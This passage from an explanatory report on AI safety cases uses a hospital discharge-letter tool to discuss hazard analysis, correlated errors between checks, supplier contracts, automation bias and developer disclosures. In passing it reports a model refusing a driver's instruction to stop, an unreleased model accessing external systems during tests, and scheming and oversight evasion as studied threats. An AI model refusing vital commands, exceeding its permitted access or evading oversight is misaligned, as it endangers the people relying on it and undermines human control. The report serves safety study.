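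He expects companies to object that STPA is slow, needs scarce expertise and depends on subjective judgement. He replies that they can begin with the losses that matter most, and that someone who already works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks. He also argues that expert judgement may be the best option for severe risks with little data. Data on the discharge tool would be easier to get, because it produces two million drafts a year and a hospital could check a sample of them.

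Mylius recommends a small pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list of hazards, and record the cost. This seems sensible for a laboratory but would be harder for the discharge tool. Analysing the tool needs details from a laboratory, a firm and at least one hospital, none of which can order the others to cooperate, whereas Google's engineers were studying their own company's service.

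Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent tests matter because Leveson developed the method and their handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FTA, FMEA and STPA with 21 students in three groups. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning for aircraft. STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements, FMEA 33% and FTA 23%. STPA was also the slowest, averaging 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for FTA, which contradicts the claim that it costs less, at least for beginners. The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of a pooled list. They don't measure how many hazards all three methods missed. I would treat the result as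 modest support for STPA, because there were only nine group sessions and the analysts were inexperienced.

A more recent paper, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), compared three systems methods on the same case. STPA showed that delays can make an otherwise correct control action useless. STECA, which looks for gaps in a system's planning documents at the early concept stage, found responsibilities with no named owner. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work adds up, showed how safeguards could weaken gradually without any single failure. FRAM is therefore probably the best of the three for finding slow drift.

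Carlucci and colleagues rejected FTA, FMEA and HAZOP on theoretical grounds without running them, so their study doesn't show which method finds the most hazards. They also acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. A safety case that cites an STPA as evidence should therefore include who did it and what they knew about the wards.

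### Language models as hazard analysts

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that makers of machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA. Both methods are slow and need experienced specialists. The paper proposes that language models do part of an STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool of this kind. For each control action, the software creates four slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots ensure that no cell in the table is empty, but the entries may still be wrong. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools may cite safety standards that don't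 exist or write requirements too vague to test. They also ran STPA on the tool itself and found hazards such as emailing a report with unresolved errors.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises earlier trials. In one, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, between 19% and 37% of the HAZOP scenarios that four leading models wrote were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 listed. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the last figure in particular is probably out of date.

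Siddique's main concern, which would remain even with better models, is that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards become less able to find new ones. They spend most of the available time checking the list (60–70%, by Siddique's own estimate), which leaves less time to look for what is missing. They also tend to doubt any hazard that the AI didn't mention, and managers who see a list appear in minutes allow less time for the whole analysis. Siddique theorises that these effects multiply. If four such effects each left 80% of an engineer's ability to find new hazards, only 41% would remain.

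Like the ward doctor, the engineer is reading a plausible draft and trying to notice what isn't there. Siddique suggests that the engineer and the AI instead analyse the system separately and merge their lists, or that the engineer finish first and then ask the AI to look for gaps. Siddique derives these recommendations from a mathematical model and doesn't test them on real teams, but they take little effort to follow.

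### When two checks fail together

Many of these analyses end by recommending another check. For example, the software firm might add a second AI model that compares each draft with the record before the doctor sees it. If the doctor and the second model each miss 10% of omissions, only 1% would get past both, provided the two checks failed independently.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several parts or safeguards fail together. McDermid and colleagues mention floods and loss of cooling as traditional examples. For AI, they are most concerned about training data, because two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. A safeguard built on the same general-purpose model as the product may also inherit the same weaknesses.

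Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two checks fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures have a shared cause that defeats both checks. The shared cause then occurs with probability βp. Each check also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and both do so together with the square of that probability. Adding the two gives:

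joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.3, this is 0.03 + 0.0049, or about 3.5%. The 0.03 comes from the shared cause. To bring the joint figure back to 1%, each check could miss only about 3.2% of omissions instead of 10%.

An independent second check would cut the omissions that doctors miss from 200 a year to 20, while one with β = 0.3 would cut them to 70. The second check is still well worth having, but a safety case that multiplied the two rates, as if the checks were independent, would understate the number of faulty letters by more than a factor of three.

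Several researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, though none have measured β for a doctor and a model that check discharge letters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

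Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so the total number of shared errors can still fall.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the probability that both accept the same false claim is:

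p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This is a close relative of the beta-factor formula. With both rates at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.28, it also gives about 3.5%.

Choosing a second model from a different family may improve the check only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula helps to explain these results. If both checks miss 10%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers joint failure from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving one check's error rate lowers it to 2.9%. So the firm should usually care more about the second model's accuracy than about who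 made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The firm could ask both models whether the hospital stopped the blood thinner, and separately whether the hospital continued it. If both models say yes to both questions, both must be wrong about one of them. The test misses the more dangerous cases, where both models consistently give the same wrong answer. The experiment used fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

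For the discharge tool, the records each checker reads matter at least as much as whether the checker is a person or a model. A pharmacist who lists the medicine changes from the full record before opening the draft will see the history page. A very accurate model from another laboratory will miss the blood thinner every time if the firm gives it only the current list and the same three days of notes.

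## Can a model be argued safe before its use is known?

The laboratory in the hospital example finished training its model before the software firm had designed the discharge tool, and the firm finished the tool before most of the 100 hospitals had heard of it. If the laboratory could supply a safety argument with the model, the firm could build on it, and each hospital could build on the firm's. The laboratory's argument would be a component safety case, which covers one part and is written before anyone knows the whole system or how people will use it. Suppliers of car electronics and railway signals already work this way. Many safety engineers doubt that the method would work for a general-purpose AI model, and some find it difficult even for an electric motor.

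### Parts that come with conditions

Chip makers sell the same product to many carmakers, so ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context". Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe how this works in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The supplier doesn't know the vehicle, so it writes down the safety requirements a carmaker would probably place on the part and the design that would probably surround it, then develops the part to meet those requirements. A carmaker that buys the part has to check whether these assumptions are true of its own vehicle. The element cannot be a complete vehicle function, such as braking, because nobody can analyse the hazards of such a function without a vehicle.

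A component maker's assumptions about how its product will be used needn't be pure guesses. Michael Frese of the chip maker Renesas told the trade magazine Electronic Specifier, in *Components taken out of context*, that his company starts from certain use cases and confirms its assumptions with carmakers and their main suppliers when development begins. He also said that a component company can't set the safety goals itself, because it doesn't deliver the whole system.

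IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires the manufacturer of any part that claims to comply to supply a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the company integrating a part typically does not know its design intimately and depends on what the manufacturer tells it. A part can also earn a rating from SC 1 to SC 4, which expresses confidence that mistakes in its design will not stop it from performing its safety function. Under the standard's definition, which appears in Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014), the rating applies only when the integrator uses the part as the manual instructs.

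Railways separate the levels most clearly. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for electronic signalling, covers both generic systems and specific applications. A supplier might write one safety case for a signalling controller, another for that controller at any level crossing of a certain type, and a third for the crossing on one particular road. The first two cases are generic, and each comes with safety application conditions, which the railway must meet for the argument to hold. A template from CRR, Ireland's rail safety regulator, allows applicants to draw on both generic kinds, but only the application-specific case can support acceptance.

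So a supplier's argument does not settle whether the finished system is safe in any of these industries. The supplier claims that the part will behave in a stated way if the buyer meets stated conditions, called the assumptions of use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call for AI laboratories to do the same, a view they reached after a trial in which a fictional robot maker tried to build on a laboratory's published safety case. They recommend that a model come with its assumptions of use, a description of how it fails and how reliable it is, and test results tied to one identified configuration. A customer could then tell which results still apply after an update.

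### Electric motors and a car that would not stop

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns what a general-purpose model can do in any setting, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading human control, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in its setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail resident. The same robot in a factory mainly needs a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they come near it. An engineer who knew only the robot, and not where it would be used, could not say which control mattered more.

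McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of safety elements out of context for this reason, and one of them has advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for cars. The motor could go on each of the four wheels, on each front wheel with one more on the rear axle, or only at the rear, with either one motor on the axle or one per wheel. If a motor on a single wheel suddenly stopped, it might pull the car sideways, while the same failure on a shared axle would slow both wheels together. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which McDermid and colleagues found more complex than analysing one actual design. An AI laboratory would face far more variety than the motor maker, because its customers use the same model to write discharge letters, computer games and contracts.

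Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long argued that safety is a property of whole systems. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander supports her view, because its parts met their specifications. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a further reason that is specific to AI. Instructions, retrieved documents, connected tools and users' habits all strongly shape what a model does, so an assessor who leaves them out is assessing a different system from the one people will use.

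An experiment with voice-controlled driving shows how a safety feature can become a hazard. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four language models in an open-source system that turns a driver's speech into commands for the car. They gave each model 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Laboratories train models to refuse some requests as a safeguard, but a car that does not stop when told to is dangerous. Some models answered in under a tenth of a second, while others that do well on different tasks took many seconds, a delay that is harmless in a chat window but too long for steering. The researchers present these results as proof that such failures exist and do not estimate how often they would happen on the road.

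Engineers who know where a model will be used can also change the model itself. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, whereas clinicians treating the same patients had made one in 3%. The engineers then added a penalty for large changes to the training objective and gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. The figure fell to 8%. This was a test on past cases and doesn't show that patients would do better. Still, a laboratory would have had no reason to add the penalty if it didn't know its model would recommend doses.

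### Where the BIG argument puts a general-purpose model

Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, as McDermid and his co-authors do, and the two groups overlap. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, joins the social and technical evidence, and starts from established safety practice. It has four kinds of module, listed here from the top down:

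- The ethics argument claims that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
- The system argument claims that the product is safe enough in its setting, including the people who work with it.
- The purpose-specific model argument claims that a model built for one task meets the safety requirements that the system argument places on it.
- The general-purpose model argument claims that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes.

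The module for a general-purpose model therefore sits at the bottom, where it can support the system argument directly or through a purpose-specific module. For the discharge tool, the hospital would probably write the system argument and the laboratory the general-purpose one. The firm would write the purpose-specific one, since it chooses the instructions and the parts of the record that the model receives. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to companies like the firm, which build on closed models they cannot inspect.

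This arrangement still gives the laboratory a limited job. Habli and colleagues accept that some behaviours are worrying whatever the use, such as hiding abilities during testing or undermining human oversight. They want laboratories to show with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, without labelling it safe or unsafe, and to leave the safety assessment until the setting is known. The motor supplier does much the same when it guarantees a maximum torque and leaves the carmaker to assess whether the car is safe.

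However, the general-purpose module is poorly suited to diffuse failures. For each of the model's dangerous capabilities, it covers whether that capability could cause an unacceptable outcome and what keeps it in check. A model that omits a tablet from a letter is not quite good enough at a harmless task. Because this is not a dangerous capability, the laboratory could complete the whole module without mentioning the problem. The firm and the hospitals would have to ask separately for evidence about such errors.

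Some of the same researchers also warn against dividing the argument too finely. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise a proposal for a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, because it splits up stages that affect one another. They are unlikely to object to every division, since Habli also led the work on BIG, which has four kinds of module. They probably accept modules when a system argument connects them, but consider them risky when each one is a safety case in its own right.

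Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go further and would rely on the model as little as possible. They distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI", think aligning opaque models is intractable, and want engineers to treat a model as an untrusted black box and put external checks around it. They concede that when AI does most of the work, the check will probably need AI too, although conventional software can check some AI output. In the hospital, a simple program could compare the draft with the record system's list of stopped medicines. It would always catch the blood thinner on the history page, but it would miss a medicine if a doctor had mentioned stopping it only in a free-text note.

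### How two arguments join

The usual way to connect a part's argument to a system's is assume-guarantee reasoning. Šljivo and colleagues describe a contract as a pair: assumptions about a component's surroundings, and guarantees about its behaviour that hold if the assumptions do. Let A be the assumptions of use, G the supplier's guarantee, K the operator's own controls and S the safety claim. The joint argument then has four steps:

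- The supplier shows that if A is true, G is true.
- The operator shows that A is true in its setting.
- The operator shows that K works in its setting.
- The operator shows that G and K together are enough for S.

If all four steps are sound, S follows. The supplier doesn't need to know anything about the operator beyond what A covers, and the operator doesn't need to look inside the model.

For the discharge tool, the hospital's immediate supplier is the software firm. The firm guarantees that at most 0.1% of drafts omit a medication change (G). The hospital shows that its doctors catch at least 90% of omissions before signing (K). The share of signed letters with an omission is then at most

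0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0001, or 0.01% (S)

That is two letters a year at a hospital with 20,000 discharges, and 200 across all 100 hospitals, as in the earlier estimate.

The multiplication is exact if 90% is the catch rate for this tool's omissions in this hospital. It is approximate if the 90% comes from somewhere else, such as a study with planted errors, because real omissions may be harder to spot.

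The laboratory can join the chain in the same way. Suppose it shows that the model leaves out a change in at most 0.04% of drafts, provided that the change is in the text the model receives, the text is below a certain length, and the customer uses the recommended instructions. The firm accepts these conditions as assumptions of use and shows that its own software fails to send the model a change in at most 0.06% of cases. The two figures add up to the firm's 0.1%. This sum is a safe upper limit whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent.

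This answers part of the electric motor objection, because the laboratory only has to state conditions that a hospital or firm can check, not imagine every hospital. Šljivo and colleagues also handle variety by dividing contracts into two kinds. A strong contract has to hold wherever the part is used, and a weak contract adds guarantees for particular settings. They tried this on software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position, which they reused in two different machines. For the discharge tool, a strong contract might require records in English. Weak contracts might guarantee an omission rate of 0.05% where the record system has a separate field for stopped medicines, and 0.4% where doctors mention them only in notes. A hospital that relies on notes would know from the start that it needed a better check.

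### A valid argument with nothing under it

A statement of the form "if A, then G" stays true when A is false, but it stops being useful. Suppose the firm measured its 0.1% omission rate in hospitals where a pharmacist had already tidied the medicines list before the tool processed it, and nobody thought to record this. A hospital without ward pharmacists could check and meet every condition on the firm's list and still have an omission rate of 0.5%. With the same 90% catch rate, it would send ten faulty letters a year instead of two, even though every sentence in the firm's safety case would still look correct.

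According to Šljivo and colleagues, ISO 26262 sets out what information a carmaker needs to integrate an element, but gives no guidance on how to capture and validate assumptions systematically. They also say it isn't practical to express all the relevant information formally. Car suppliers can partly make up for these gaps by talking to their customers early, as Renesas does, but a laboratory that sells access to a model through a web page will never speak to most of its customers.

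A supplier can also make its own task easier by assuming too much. If the firm's conditions include "a qualified clinician verifies every draft against the full record", almost any model can be argued safe, because the clinician is assumed to catch its errors. The clinician's check is a transferred control, a safety measure that the supplier's argument relies on and the operator must carry out. Such controls are acceptable in themselves and common in safety manuals, but the hospital has to be able to carry this one out, and reading a ten-day record in full may take longer than writing the letter from scratch.

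In the worst case, the two organisations' arguments form a loop. The firm may worry little about omissions because doctors read every draft, and the hospital may give doctors only 30 seconds per draft because the firm has tested the tool. In the notation above, the firm has argued that if K holds, the tool is good enough, and the hospital has argued that if the tool is good enough, K holds. Both statements can be true even if the tool is poor and the doctors catch very little. The Goal Structuring Notation forbids loops within a diagram, but this loop runs through two organisations' documents, and neither document contains a loop on its own. To break it, at least one of the firm and the hospital has to test its claim without relying on the other's. The firm could count omissions in drafts that no doctor has corrected, or the hospital could time its doctors and measure what they miss.

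### Better drafts, weaker checks

Even when both parties test their claims honestly, the two claims may not stay true together. K is a fixed fact about the hospital in the argument, but doctors read more or less carefully depending on how often they find something wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, either by following its wrong advice or by overlooking what it fails to mention. A doctor reading a discharge draft with a missing medicine is prone to the second kind of mistake.

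In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers carried out a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than those without one. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled several trials of software that advises clinicians. When the software gave wrong advice, the risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher than without the software.

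These comparisons are between people with an aid and people without one. They do not establish how quickly a doctor's catch rate falls as drafts improve, and that is the figure a hospital would need. The arithmetic does show how much is at stake. The rates in this table are invented, for one hospital with 20,000 drafts a year:

| Drafts with an omission | Omissions that doctors catch | Faulty letters sent per year |
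|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 4 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 2 |
| 0.01% | None | 2 |

From the first row to the second, the tool makes a tenth as many omissions, but patients gain nothing because doctors miss ten times as large a share of them. If the catch rate falls to 80%, twice as many faulty letters go out with the better tool as with the worse one. A fall of this size is plausible because each doctor would see only a tenth as many omissions.

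As the last row shows, the objection no longer applies once the tool can meet the target unaided, because it then doesn't matter whether anyone reads the drafts. The problem is in the middle range, where the tool is good enough that doctors check its drafts less carefully but still needs their checks to meet the target.

Besides workload and habit, Habli and colleagues point out that staff may lack the confidence to disagree with an AI if their organisation makes dissent uncomfortable. They count over-reliance among the matters that a system argument has to address. Over-reliance also affects who has to act after an update. When the firm brings in a better model, it naturally revises G and leaves the rest of the argument alone. But the hospital's figure for K came from doctors who were reading the old drafts. The hospital therefore has to measure K again even though nothing on its wards has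 changed, and it will not know to do this unless it hears about the update.

### Modules and machine-readable claims

Organisations that argue safety jointly need a way to refer to each other's arguments. The modular form of GSN puts each argument in a module, drawn as a folder. An "away goal" is a claim that one module uses and another module supports. The hospital's module might have the top goal "At most 0.01% of signed letters omit a medication change". An ordinary goal about the doctors' catch rate would sit beneath it, alongside an away goal about the omission rate, labelled with the name of the firm's module. In the BIG diagrams, a solid circle on a link means several modules may be needed, a hollow circle means the link is optional, and a diamond marks a choice between modules.

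A modular safety case lets an organisation replace one module without rewriting the others, as long as the claims at the boundary stay the same. Because developers update AI models every few months, this would save a lot of work. But an away goal only refers to a claim supported in another module, so if the firm keeps its module confidential, a reviewer at the hospital sees the claim without the evidence. Automation bias can also make a change in one module affect another even when the claim at the boundary improves, because staff may check a better model's output less carefully. Unchanged links in the diagram therefore don't prove that the rest of the argument still holds.

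Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes automating the joining of safety claims. The basic unit of its Composable Assurance Framework is a "formal safety assertion", a record that software can read. It contains the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence, and the context in which the claim is valid. A digital fingerprint ties the record to an exact version of a model or dataset. Propagation rules update an assertion after engineers make a change, aggregation rules combine assertions about several components, and dependency rules make one claim valid only if certain others are.

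Zhao demonstrates the framework on a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and engineers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software computes a new figure by weighting each group by its size:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

Under a later rule, a model's performance scores count only if its training run finished properly. After release, a monitor checks a sample of 1,000 live answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. That is above both the 3% limit for alerting an engineer and the 4% limit for restoring the previous version, so the system does both.

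The prototype shows that software can keep such records current and enforce a policy on them without waiting for a committee. It is a single illustrative case, as Zhao acknowledges, and it does not test whether the combining rules give the right answers. The 92% figure is correct for the collection of documents, but it holds for users only if their questions draw on old and new documents in the same proportions as the collection. If half the questions concern the new material, as they might after a change in hospital drug policy, the figure is 87.5%.

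Another example rule has a similar weakness. When two models vote, Zhao suggests taking the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate, so 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if they never fail on the same input, both are right only 40% of the time, and the vote is tied on the other 60%. The estimate is then conservative only if the system breaks enough of those ties correctly, which can't be determined from the scores.

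Zhao also accepts that the framework works best where evidence is certain and easy to measure. Where something is hard to measure, Zhao proposes adding a signed review by a human expert, without which the software will not approve a release. The discharge tool has a different problem. Its failures are easy to define but so rare that a sample of 1,000 drafts would contain one omission on average. If the true rate tripled, the next sample would contain about three, but about one sample in twelve would contain three or more even if the rate had not changed.

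## What do AI developers publish, and can a customer build on it?

The software firm in the hospital example needs to know how often the laboratory's model leaves out something that was in the text, how that rate changes with the length of the text, and whether the figures still apply after an update. The most capable general-purpose models, or frontier models, come with extensive documentation, but most of it concerns whether the model could help cause a catastrophe.

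The system card, which some developers call a model card, is the closest thing to what the firm needs. It describes a new model, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards the developer added. It may include scores on medical questions or figures on how often the model invents facts. The firm could use these to decide which models to try first, but could not copy them into its safety case, because the developer measured them on its own test questions and not on ward records.

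Developers also apply some conclusions about one model to the next without a new test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in the model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will also stay below it. This may be reasonable where the threshold includes a safety margin. It would not work for omissions, because a new model can be better at most tasks but worse at copying a medicines list in full.

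Haste may also affect the quality of these documents. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in an October 2026 essay that it rushes from launch to launch with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

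### Safety cases for severe risks

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy for the most serious risks, and safety cases play a different part in each. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests new frontier models for "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and the automation of AI research. If a model reaches one, Google adds a safety case to its risk assessment, and an internal governance body decides before external release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very capable at AI research.

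A model that reaches only a lower, "tracked" level gets a risk assessment but no safety case. If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google deems it acceptable for release under the framework. The framework covers only significant and severe risks from dangerous capabilities, so a model that leaves stopped medicines out of one letter in ten could pass.

Google addresses other risks in launch reviews, with separate reviews for models and for the applications its teams build on them (Google, 2026). A discharge tool built by Google would therefore face a second review, but a software firm that builds the same tool on the same model has to organise that review itself.

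Anthropic's main document is the risk report. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for what these reports contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026 and announced new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). A published report gives a customer more to read than a promise to pause did, but the policy still concerns catastrophic risks.

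OpenAI applies the term "safety case" to an earlier stage, a model's training. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned training run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

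Some of the details would improve any safety case. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the people running the training have to answer. Each of the senior leaders who review the case, including the heads of research and safety, can veto the run. Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI was still introducing these practices internally.

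But in such a case OpenAI would be claiming that it can safely continue a training run on its own computers. The model is unfinished at that point, and no firm has built anything on it. An integrator would benefit mainly from OpenAI's stated intention to notify affected third parties of serious incidents as soon as possible and to publish its findings when an investigation ends. Feakins and colleagues' objection to a separate safety case for pretraining also applies here, because what happens in one stage of training affects the later ones.

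### Reports under European and Californian law

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs the Code assesses a model's systemic risks in full before putting it on the market and sends a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

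Those conditions are closer to assumptions of use than anything else in these documents. However, the report goes to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, not to customers. The chapter also covers only models and explicitly excludes the systems that others build from them, although developers should take into account the software that a model will foreseeably be part of. Signatories recognise that it is important to cooperate with downstream companies, which may include agreeing to share information, but a small software firm would have little power to insist on such an agreement.

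OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the European rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and to revise a report if new integrations increase the risk. Such revisions could help customers if someone tells OpenAI about the integration.

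The AI Act separately requires developers to give integrators enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum list in its annex includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of inputs, and information about the training data, but not error rates.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a yearly framework on catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model that states the model's intended uses and any restrictions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the principle behind the law, which is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal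 frameworks.

California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so it largely excludes diffuse failures. If the discharge tool harms ten patients a year across the 100 hospitals, the total passes 50 in the sixth year, but the harm comes from more than 50 separate incidents.

The software firm could take the following from these documents:

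| Document | Main readers | Useful to the firm | Missing for the discharge tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | Scores for comparing models, some known weaknesses | Omission rate on long patient records |
| Google's safety case | Google's internal reviewers | Little, unless Google publishes it | Any claim about ordinary mistakes |
| Anthropic's risk report | Anyone, with redactions | Anthropic's view of catastrophic risks | Any claim about one product |
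| OpenAI's safety case for training | OpenAI's leaders and auditors | Published findings after a serious incident | Any claim about the finished model in use |
| EU model report | The AI Office | Conditions under which the justification fails, if the developer shares them | Harm from small errors |
| EU documentation for integrators | Companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, maximum input size | Test results |
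| SB 53 report | Anyone | Intended uses and restrictions | Harm spread over many incidents |

### A robot maker borrows a safety case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that covered only scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. They then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have the abilities it would need. This is an inability argument, which rests on what a model cannot do. A control argument rests on the safeguards around the model, and an alignment argument rests on the model not trying to do harm.

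An attempt to reuse this case led Barrett and colleagues to call for assumptions of use. For 12 weeks, four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on behalf of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. The chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster and more cheaply. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code that humans write, so the team only had to address any risk the agent might add. The company's limits were losses below $10 million and a very low risk of physical harm.

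Google DeepMind's safety case did not transfer because its assumptions A, its guarantee G and its argument that G follows from A all fell short.

The case covered Google's internal use of the model, so it could rely on the assumption that Google's own oversight existed and was good enough. RobotCorp would buy the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the "inability" case was in effect a control case, because its claim depended on safeguards that no customer receives.

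The guarantee was also too weak. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause "severe harm" but had not defined the term. The outside reviewers, who needed a definition, chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The $1 billion is therefore their reading and not Google DeepMind's own figure. It is 100 times RobotCorp's limit, and a bound on very large losses does not carry over to smaller ones, since

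P(loss > $10 million) ≥ P(loss > $1 billion)

RobotCorp needs an upper limit on the left-hand side, but a sound version of the case would put one on the right-hand side, which could be much smaller. A $50 million loss would be consistent with the published claim, yet five times what the company would accept.

The third problem was unresolved defeaters. Google DeepMind's researchers had listed some themselves, and the reviewers added others. They pointed out that ordinary mistakes have caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a faulty software release sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which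 makes it the weaker counterexample, but it is 46 times RobotCorp's limit.

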